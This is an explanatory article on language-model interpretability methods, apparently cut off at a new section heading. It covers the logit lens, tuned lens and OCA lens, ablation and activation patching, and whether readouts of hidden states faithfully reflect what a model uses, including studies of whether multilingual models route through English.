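# Does projecting hidden states into output-logit space make interpretability findings more faithful to behavior?

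## Hidden states, output logits and what makes a finding faithful

A language model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To do this, it computes long, unlabeled vectors of numbers called hidden states. Interpretability research tries to find out what they represent. One common method uses the model's own output layer to convert a hidden state from the middle of the computation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. This conversion is called projection into logit space. Researchers then read the tokens with the highest scores. The method is appealing because it produces words, but those words may not describe anything that the model's behavior depends on.

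### One token's path through a transformer

Given the prompt "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a competent model continues with "red". The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each. At the position of the last token, "is", this vector initially encodes little besides the identity of that word. Every layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

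A layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms what has collected there. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)},$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the summed output of the heads and $m^{(\ell)}$ the output of the feed-forward network. Layers have no other channel to one another, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) takes as its opening proposition. On the planet prompt, one can imagine heads gathering "planet", "fourth" and "Sun" at the last position, a middle layer adding a vector for Mars, and a later layer turning Mars and color into red. Mars would then be a known intermediate: the model needs it, but it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

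After the last layer $L$, a final normalization rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into one logit per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(L)}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, so a direction in the residual stream that raises all logits equally can change the logits a lot without affecting the output probabilities. The effect of raising a single logit by a given amount also varies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability.

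Because the residual stream is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, the logits also split into a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that multiplying the output of a single head or feed-forward network by $W_U$ gives that component's own contribution to the logit of "red", provided one treats the normalization scale as fixed. This is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the output when someone alters the component and all later layers respond. Either effect can be large while the other is small. A component with no direct effect on the logits may still produce information that a later layer uses. Another may contribute strongly to the right answer, yet removing it changes the output little because other heads compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backup behavior made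 up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

All this assumes a single residual stream per position. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash models have four parallel streams, with learned mixing between them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which studies this kind of architecture, warns that most existing interpretability techniques do not carry over directly.

### Why $W_U$ fits only the last layer

Standard training compares the final probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. $W_U$ receives vectors only from the last layer, so nothing in the objective requires a vector from layer 10 to make sense when multiplied by $W_U$.

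Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) wanted models to save computation by stopping at an early layer. In *LayerSkip*, they applied the final normalization and $W_U$ to every layer of the 32-layer Llama 1 7B while it completed a Python function. The top tokens in the early layers looked irrelevant. Later layers converged on the final prediction, but not steadily. For one token, "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost that position somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. On average, a token needed 23.45 layers. These results come from a single prompt, so they are an illustration and are less informative than the team's remedy. To make earlier layers readable, the team added a term to the training loss that scores the output of $W_U$ at those layers too.

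Residual connections do give some reason to apply $W_U$ to earlier layers. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so neighboring layers resemble each other, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) notes that the last layers often barely update it. On that basis, the paper treats the hidden state of any layer as if it were the output of the last one. How far back this works has to be tested. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the covariance of hidden states often changes sharply at the final layer, which suggests that $W_U$ may decode earlier hidden states incorrectly.

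### Changing a hidden state and measuring the result

Researchers test whether part of a hidden state matters by changing it and running the rest of the model. Four kinds of change are common in this literature.

Ablation removes a direction or a whole component from the model's computation. To remove the direction of a unit vector $v$, it replaces $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$. To remove a component, it sets the component's output to zero or to its average over a dataset. On the planet prompt, one could remove the "Mars" direction at a middle layer and check whether "red" is still the top prediction.

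Steering adds a direction $v$ to the hidden state, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding enough of the "Earth" direction might change the answer to "blue".

A swap exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, defines it as follows. Put the vectors for the source and target tokens side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. Compute $c = V^{\dagger} h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, to find how much of each vector $h$ contains. Exchange the two numbers and write the difference back:

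$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ is the exchange. Swapping "Mars" and "Earth" should change "red" to "blue". In the study's own example, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6".

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a real run of the model on another prompt. For example, one could run "The color of the planet third from the Sun is", save the hidden state at some layer and position, and paste it into the run on the original prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to ablation in most situations because the two prompts can differ in only one respect. Here both are in English and ask for a planet's color, so a changed answer points to the part of the model that deals with which planet it is. Pasting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether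 the original state was necessary for the answer, while pasting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer.

The size of the effect needs a measure. If the question is about red against blue, the difference between those two logits is the natural choice. To compare whole outputs, researchers use the KL divergence. For an original distribution $P$ and a changed distribution $Q$,

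$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "red" 90% and "blue" 10%, and after an ablation gives each 50%. The divergence is then $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. The measure picks up any shift at all, including shifts that have nothing to do with planets.

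### Decodable, predictive, used

Suppose a projection of layer 20 ranks "Mars" first. Someone reporting this might mean that the planet can be identified from layer 20. They might mean that the readout predicts the model's answer, which is "red" when the readout shows "Mars" and "blue" when it shows "Earth". Or they might mean that the model uses this representation of Mars to produce "red". These claims are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

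Decodability is the weakest evidence that a finding is faithful. It is usually tested with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a highly accurate probe gives no evidence that the model uses the information. Predicting the model's output is stronger evidence, but it is still a correlation. For example, a model asked for the color of the fourth planet may have learned directly that the fourth planet is red, with "Mars" appearing in its hidden states only as a by-product. The "Mars" readout would then track the answer perfectly, but deleting "Mars" from the hidden states would not change the answer.

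*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap precise using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association (whether A goes along with B), the next is intervention (whether changing A changes B), and the top is the counterfactual (whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case). Evidence from one rung is not enough to justify claims on a higher one. In the paper's example, if hidden states at a layer differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, refusal is decodable there. But the layer may not compute refusal, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the hidden state and the refusal. More decoding can't distinguish these possibilities, but replacing the hidden state and measuring the refusal rate can. Decodability and prediction of the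 output are therefore both evidence of association only, however accurate the readout is.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. This was a pilot study that inferred a claim's strength largely from its verb ("encodes", "mediates"), so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false results. The authors blame the field's immature terminology.

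The Claude study shows that a readout can reflect content the model uses for one task but not for another. The model was given a Spanish passage that never named its language, along with one of four tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at comparable rates in all four. The experimenters then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. The model now answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence planted in the text. The pattern held, with few exceptions, across eight passages. The readouts alone could not have revealed this difference between the tasks, so evidence that the model uses some content for one behavior doesn't show that it uses that content for others.

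Causal faithfulness is the degree to which changing what a method identifies changes the model's behavior as the method predicts. If ablating the "Mars" direction makes the model produce gibberish, the behavior has changed, but not in the way we would expect if the direction meant Mars. If swapping "Mars" with "Earth" changes the answer to "blue", the match with the prediction is much less likely to be an accident. Joshi and colleagues argue that even successful steering shows only a way to influence the behavior, which may combine several concepts or work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

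### Should the output be the reference point?

One argument for projecting hidden states into logit space is that the training loss depends only on the final logits. If a feature of a hidden state never affects a logit, at its own position or a later one, training produces no gradient that reinforces it. Features can affect behavior only through the output, so it seems sensible to weigh hidden states by their effect on the logits. Projection is also more practical than probing. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, observe that probes need separate training and a list of labels chosen in advance, so their results may reveal little about the task the model itself learned. $W_U$ is already part of the model and covers the whole vocabulary.

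Some of the Claude results favor this view. The researchers split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part built from token-linked directions and a remainder. The token-linked part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped concepts in a task where the model thinks of an item and names it, swapping the token-linked part brought the new item into the top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. But naming a word is the task on which token-linked directions should do best, and these directions were built using the average influence of later layers as well as $W_U$.

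The case against accepts that everything passes through the logits in the end and denies that it must already point toward them. In a model with one layer, leaving out normalization, the logits are

$$z = W_U x + W_U a + W_U\, m(x + a),$$

where $x$ is the token's embedding, $a$ the output of attention and $m$ the feed-forward network. Let $a$ be a vector that $W_U$ maps to zero. The middle term vanishes, and a direct projection shows nothing. But $a$ is also an input to $m$, and it can decide the answer from there. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize" has this shape: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". The head is indispensable, and what it writes is a message to the neuron.

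Real models have room for many such messages. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, the token embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, leaving most dimensions free for layers to pass information to one another. *Talking Heads* found that layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives positional information in early layers as an example of content that may be orthogonal to $W_U$. Exact orthogonality is probably rare, because $W_U$ covers many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so every direction will usually have at least a small effect on the logits. That effect may still be too small to show up in any list of top tokens.

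So the two sides differ over how much of the computation between a hidden state and the output a projection can safely skip. The logit lens skips all of it by applying $W_U$ directly to the hidden state. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the other two main lenses replace that computation, the tuned lens with a learned map for each layer and the Jacobian lens with an average of how the last layer responds to small changes in the layer under study.

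## Reading a layer with the logit lens or the tuned lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to project a hidden state onto output tokens. It treats the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as if it had come from the last layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big).$$

In effect, it replaces everything that layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ would add with zero.

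### What it showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger, introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*. The test model was the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the test text was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual top token was usually near the top of the ranking, and later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates. After "model with 175", for example, the readout ranked "million" first for a while and then settled on a comma. The abstract itself continues with "billion".

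The post first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because after one layer the readout was closer to the final output than to the current token. Two commenters then suggested measuring the KL divergence from the input instead of from the output. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the jump after the first layer was far smaller in this direction, so the choice of measure had exaggerated the effect. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of roughly 50,000.

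In another prompt, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readout at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about this rare word to copy it, but for most of the network that information did not appear in the readout at that position. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the readout shows only some of the information in the hidden states.

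The logit lens works only if a direction that stands for "million" at the last layer stands for roughly the same thing at layer 20. The post describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vectors in some arbitrary way and then works in the rotated coordinates. This model would hold the same information and produce the same text, but its logit-lens readouts would be gibberish. An unreadable layer is therefore no evidence that the information is absent.

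Real transformers are less likely to switch coordinates in this way, though a particular model still could. They have residual connections, and they are usually trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favors many small changes over a few big ones.

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open family of models with a similar design. Keeping the last layer in the calculation instead of skipping it only partly helped. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the readouts of GPT-Neo-2.7B still made no sense before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the one the model had just read, instead of a prediction of the next token.

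The logit lens is also biased, a subtler fault that appears only in averages. If the lens gave unbiased early estimates of the model's final output, the probability it assigns to each vocabulary item, averaged over a large body of text, would match the same average for the final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the paper found a KL divergence between the two averages of around 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart, despite the models' very different sizes. A series of logit-lens readouts is therefore hard to interpret as a belief that changes with new evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict much of the change in advance.

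*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gives a concrete example of such a bias. The study connected image inputs to a language model with 743 billion parameters and tested whether a lens could tell dogs from cats. On image patches showing a cat, in pictures that contained no dog, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" until about layer 45. Someone who had tested only dog pictures would have seen the same ranking in those layers and might have called the lens accurate. The comparison used only twelve images, but other studies can easily run the same control by applying the lens to inputs where the concept is missing and counting how often its token still outranks the correct one.

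Part of the trouble comes from the geometry of hidden states. A few dimensions can have far higher variance than the rest, and they are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such dimensions that dominate the covariance (how the dimensions vary together). The final normalization rescales the whole vector, so one huge coordinate shrinks the contribution of all the others. Even after the tuned-lens researchers removed the two outliers, the covariance drifted steadily from layer to layer, and layers farther apart differed more.

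Careful users now restrict the method accordingly. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers, where the tokens are legible. It treats the results as evidence that the information can be decoded and makes no causal claim.

### Do multilingual models "think in English"?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama-2 passes through English when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. English made up 89.7% of the model's training data. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with its translation left blank. The team chose words whose Chinese and English translations were both single tokens, so they could read both probabilities directly from the logit lens at each layer.

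In the 80-layer version of the model, the readout went through three stages. Up to layer 40 it was close to uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with 15 for a perfectly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70 the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits, and the English word dominated. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word dominated instead. The pattern was similar in the smaller versions and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing Chinese word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the English stage was weaker, and Chinese rose alongside English.

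This looks like a model that translates "fleur" into "flower" and "flower" into "花". Wendler and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, because a second measurement pointed elsewhere. They computed what they call token energy, which measures how close a hidden state lies to the rows of $W_U$:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat U h\|^2 / \|h\|^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat U \hat U^{\top}\|_F^2}.$$

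Here $\hat U$ is $W_U$ with every row scaled to length 1, and $v$ is the number of tokens. The numerator is the average squared cosine between $h$ and the token vectors. The denominator is the same average among the token vectors, so a value of 1 means $h$ is as close to the tokens as they are to one another. Token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. So during the whole English stage, most of the hidden state pointed in directions that matter little for the logits. The authors suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

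The readout alone can't settle the matter. *Week 1*, from Northeastern University's interpretability course, presents the finding to students as a problem and lists rival explanations. The model was trained mostly on English text, so $W_U$ may map almost any vector more readily onto English tokens. The pattern may also be an artifact of how the tokenizer splits words. Or the English content may be real but play no part in producing the answer.

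The suspicion about $W_U$ has a specific mechanism behind it. A logit is a dot product, so it depends on the length of the token's vector $e_i$ as well as its direction:

$$z_i = \|h\|\,\|e_i\|\cos\theta_i.$$

In Llama-2 70B, the normalized hidden states have a length of about 90, and the token vectors have a mean length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose two token vectors both have a cosine of 0.1 with the hidden state, but one is of average length and the other is one standard deviation longer. Their logits are 13.7 and 15.8, so the token with the longer vector gets about eight times the probability. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), a study of models that slip into the wrong language, found that tokens from languages with plenty of training text tend to have longer vectors. Dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector removes the advantage of longer vectors.

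It is doubtful that vector length explains the English stage. *Language Confusion Gate* found long vectors for both English and Chinese and concluded that length can't explain confusion between the two. This may not apply to Llama-2, since Chinese was only 0.13% of its training data. Long vectors also don't always belong to common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, tokens with a low probability of being generated tend to have longer vectors.

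A general preference for English also doesn't explain why the readout picks the right word, since an English-heavy $W_U$ might favor "the" or "house" as much as "flower". But it could make the readout favor "flower" over "花" if a hidden state were about equally close to both. The tokenizer may matter too, since Wendler and colleagues saw less of a detour through English where the other language had single tokens for its words.

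Patching avoids the problem because it measures the model's real output instead of applying $W_U$ to a middle layer. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, two translation prompts. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They took the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt and pasted it into the second, one layer at a time. When they patched layer 11 or earlier, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16, it answered "limone", Italian for "lemon". From layer 17, it answered "libro", Italian for "book".

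The hidden state at the last position therefore encodes the output language by about layer 12, several layers before it encodes the concept. In the logit-lens results for the same model, English words appear only in the second half of the network. When the readout shows "flower", the hidden state already contains the information that the answer must be in Chinese, but the readout doesn't show it. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual questions found the concept first and the language later, so the order seems to depend on the task.

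Their main experiment tested whether languages share concepts. They ran several prompts that contained the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged the hidden states at that word, and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. If the model stored "book" separately for each language, averaging should have mixed up the representations and made the translation worse. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair did not raise the probability. Other models gave the same result, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, the second of which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

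This is good evidence for shared concepts, but it does not show that they are neutral between languages. If the model converted every input into something close to the English "book", averaging over five languages would preserve the concept just as well.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that multilingual models tilt toward English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the hidden states. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, whose training was the least multilingual of the four, and for 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered 23 languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya they seldom appeared for prepositions and articles. This unevenness counts against the idea that $W_U$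 is simply biased toward English, since such a bias should affect "the" as much as "lake".

These are still readouts, so Schut and colleagues added a steering experiment. For each of 72 target words, they built steering vectors from sentences in different languages, then added them to the hidden states while the model wrote in a given language. A trial succeeded if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent. Vectors built from English sentences worked best, even compared with vectors built from the output language. The procedure doesn't use $W_U$ to choose the vectors, so an English-heavy $W_U$ can't be the cause. But the English vectors may work better only because they contain less noise, since models have seen far more English and may encode it more cleanly.

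*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) ran the logit lens and patching on the same prompts. For output in Norwegian Nynorsk from an English source, the lens's probability for Latin script was flat at about 0.50 through layer 15 and reached 0.94 by layer 19. The probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 through layer 23 and jumped to 0.38 at layer 24. The study concludes that the middle layers default to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script before the model shifts to its target language. Patching mostly reproduced these onsets, so the English stage is unlikely to be just an artifact of projection, but part of the effect may come from the prompt because the source language was English.

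The interventions thus support Wendler and colleagues' cautious 2024 reading that Llama-2 and similar models use concepts shared by several languages, and that these concepts probably lie closer to English than to other languages. The logit lens correctly showed this closeness to English but gave a misleading picture of the mechanism, because a list of tokens can only show a concept as a word in some language, and the list left out the information about which language to answer in.

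### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to fix the drift between layers by translating each hidden state into the final layer's coordinates before applying $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(A_\ell\, h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\big).$$

Each layer has its own affine map, which the paper calls a translator, consisting of the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$. The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for directions whose role changes between layer $\ell$ and the end of the model.

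Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts each translator to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final output distribution to the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)})\big)\Big].$$

Every translator starts as the identity map, so training begins from the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Keeping the model's own $W_U$ greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. A translator matrix is $d \times d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, while a new output matrix for every layer would need a row for each of 50,000 to 250,000 vocabulary tokens. The researchers also found that new output matrices took longer to train and often ended up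 predicting worse.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compared the two lenses by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The tuned lens had lower perplexity and much smaller bias than the logit lens across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which range up to 20 billion parameters. Translators trained on one layer also worked on neighboring layers with little loss. A set trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B.

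*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the improvement layer by layer for a 12-layer model, as the share of 204,800 tokens that each lens predicted correctly:

| Hidden state | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

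The two lenses must give the same result at the last layer, where the hidden state needs no translation. The tuned lens's proportional advantage over the logit lens is largest in the early layers.

The correction works less well on some models than others. Many models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) trained tuned lenses on three pairs of models and found that, in each pair, the tied model's early layers were harder to match to the output. GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens does so badly, is one of the tied models, but tying can't be the whole reason because GPT-2 is tied too. The OLMo pair is the clearest evidence because it compares separate training runs within one family, while the other two pairs also differ in size or architecture.

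The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens, but this is an advantage only if the output is what one wants to read. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because a translator trained to reproduce the final Chinese answer would learn to turn an English-leaning hidden state into a Chinese token, erasing the pattern they wanted to study.

### Testing whether lens and model rely on the same directions

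Predicting the output well is only correlational evidence, so the tuned-lens researchers also ran two causal tests, one on the size of effects and one on their direction.

The procedure for the test of size, which the paper calls causal basis extraction, starts with the lens alone. Choose a unit vector $v$ and ablate it by setting the hidden state's component along $v$ to its average over the dataset. Write $r(h, v)$ for the result. The influence of $v$ on the lens $f$ is the resulting change in the lens's output:

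$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big].$$

An optimizer searched for the direction $v$ with the greatest influence on the lens's output, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on, producing a ranked list. The researchers then ablated each direction in the model itself, at every position, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

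At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two sets of effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the directions ranked in the same order by their effect on the lens and on the model. The researchers found no direction that influenced the lens but not the model, which is the failure one would most expect from a probe that relies on coincidences. The model did use some information that barely affected the lens, since even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits (0.0014 nats).

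A direction could still strongly affect both outputs while pushing the lens toward "dog" and the model toward "car". The other test, stimulus-response alignment, checks for this. It replaces the part of the hidden state that lies along the lens's ten most influential directions at a layer with the corresponding part from another randomly chosen text. The replacement values are realistic because the model produced them. The change in the lens's output is the stimulus, and the change in the model's output is the response.

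The test compares how an intervention changes the log probabilities in the lens's output and in the model's output. If the intervention doubles the probability of "dog" relative to other tokens in both outputs, the two changes point in the same direction, even if "dog" started at 2% in one and 20% in the other. The test measures alignment as the cosine similarity between the changes, giving rare tokens less weight. A value of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

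These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on spurious features, but they don't show that its tokens correctly name what the model is computing. The tests compare output distributions, and the lens is already trained to match the model's output, so directions that affect the model's output will tend to affect the lens's output too. Later interventions on named concepts were less favorable to the tuned lens.

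### The OCA lens

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced the translator with parts of the model itself. They note that the logit lens amounts to zero ablation of every later layer. A later layer might never output zero in normal use, so zeroing it can introduce false information as well as remove true information. They instead propose replacing a component's output with a constant trained to change the model's predictions as little as possible.

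On a task where GPT-2-small must work out which of two people received an object, Li and Janson ablated attention heads and feed-forward networks one at a time. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant caused 11.1% of the loss that replacing it with zero caused. They reasoned that the extra loss came from zero being an unsuitable replacement value, since both methods remove all information about the input.

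To read layer $\ell$, the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens keeps the hidden state at the last position and runs the later layers, but replaces the output of each later attention layer at that position with a trained constant. This prevents any further information from arriving from earlier words. The later feed-forward networks still operate normally, so the model's own nonlinear computation translates the hidden state. The OCA lens also has far fewer parameters to train than the tuned lens. For GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, one OCA lens needs at most 76,800 parameters, while the matrix of one tuned-lens translator has 2.56 million.

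On GPT-2-XL, the OCA lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, while the tuned lens's loss did not fall that low even at the last layer. Li and Janson then measured versions of the same two causal properties: whether interventions that affect the lens more also affect the model more, and whether they move the two outputs in the same direction. The OCA lens scored significantly better on both measures across all layers. Li and Janson used a faster approximation to causal basis extraction because the original search was compute-intensive and unstable, but other kinds of intervention gave similar results.

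Some of this advantage follows from the OCA lens's design. It contains the model's later feed-forward networks, so it responds to many changes as the model does. That makes it better for measuring how much of the final prediction is already available at a given position, but it is a less direct reading of the hidden state. If "red" appears in the readout, either the hidden state already contained "red" or the later feed-forward networks computed it from "Mars".

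### What the bias term contributes in early layers

The tuned lens's readouts can differ from the logit lens's mainly because of its bias term $b_\ell$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the directions that the two lenses assign to the same token. Their cosine similarity was about 0.9 in layers 0 to 33, so the matrix $A_\ell$ barely changed the directions. The readouts were still very different, but the KL divergence between them dropped to nearly zero when the researchers removed $b_\ell$ from the tuned lens.

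In those layers the tuned lens is therefore approximately

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big),$$

with the same $b_\ell$ for every prompt. A constant can improve prediction a good deal. If it points toward commas and common words such as "the", it lowers the average KL divergence on almost any text. But it carries no information about the text at hand. The study concludes that the early advantage of the tuned lens over the logit lens comes from a term that ignores the input.

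This affects how to read the scores in the table above. *Darkness Visible* describes the tuned lens as correcting underestimates in early layers, and the lens added an average of 6.3 percentage points over layers 0 to 3. That gain in top-1 accuracy could come from a better reading of the hidden state or from a better default guess. The two models may differ, but researchers have to rule out a better default guess before treating such a gain as information recovered from an early layer.

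*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reached a different view. It found that very frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's early readouts, while most top tokens in the logit lens's early readouts fall outside the thousand most frequent. The authors checked whether training the translators had created this pattern and concluded that the frequent tokens reflect information in the early layers themselves. The finding on Claude makes that harder to accept as a general rule, because removing the bias term directly tests where the difference between the lenses comes from. The same test is easy to run on any tuned lens by removing $b_\ell$ and measuring how much of the advantage is left.

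The causal tests do not rule this problem out. A constant does not change with the hidden state, so it cannot by itself produce a response to an ablation. The 0.89 correlation also comes from layer 18 of Pythia 410M, well past the early layers. A tuned lens can therefore respond faithfully to changes late in the network even if its scores at early layers come from a default guess.

### What the translator learns from

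The training target matters as much as the form of the map. The tuned lens learns from the model's own output distribution, including its mistakes. Training it on the correct answers instead would improve its predictions, but it might then find information in the hidden state that the model never uses.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with long sequences made up of two or three distinct letters. The sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a letter at each step. The researchers had designed the process, so they knew the true probability of every next letter. They trained tuned lenses on those probabilities, and in most cases the readouts were closer to the truth than the model's final output. The hidden states therefore contained enough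 information for a better prediction than the model made. The method is sound for testing whether that information exists, which was their aim, but they warn that a translator trained this way may pick up mechanisms the model does not use.

They also trained the standard tuned lens, which learns from the model's output and never sees the true probabilities. Its readouts at early to middle layers were again closer to the true probabilities than the final output was, and here the training target can't explain the extra accuracy. They suggest that a nearly optimal prediction forms partway through the network and that later layers move the output away from it, perhaps because patterns learned from ordinary text override it.

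Training a translator on the model's output is therefore safer for explaining the model's behavior. But the translator can still learn to predict what later layers will compute, and in practice the tuned lens often shows the eventual answer instead of the intermediate steps.

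## Reading a layer through the average Jacobian of later layers

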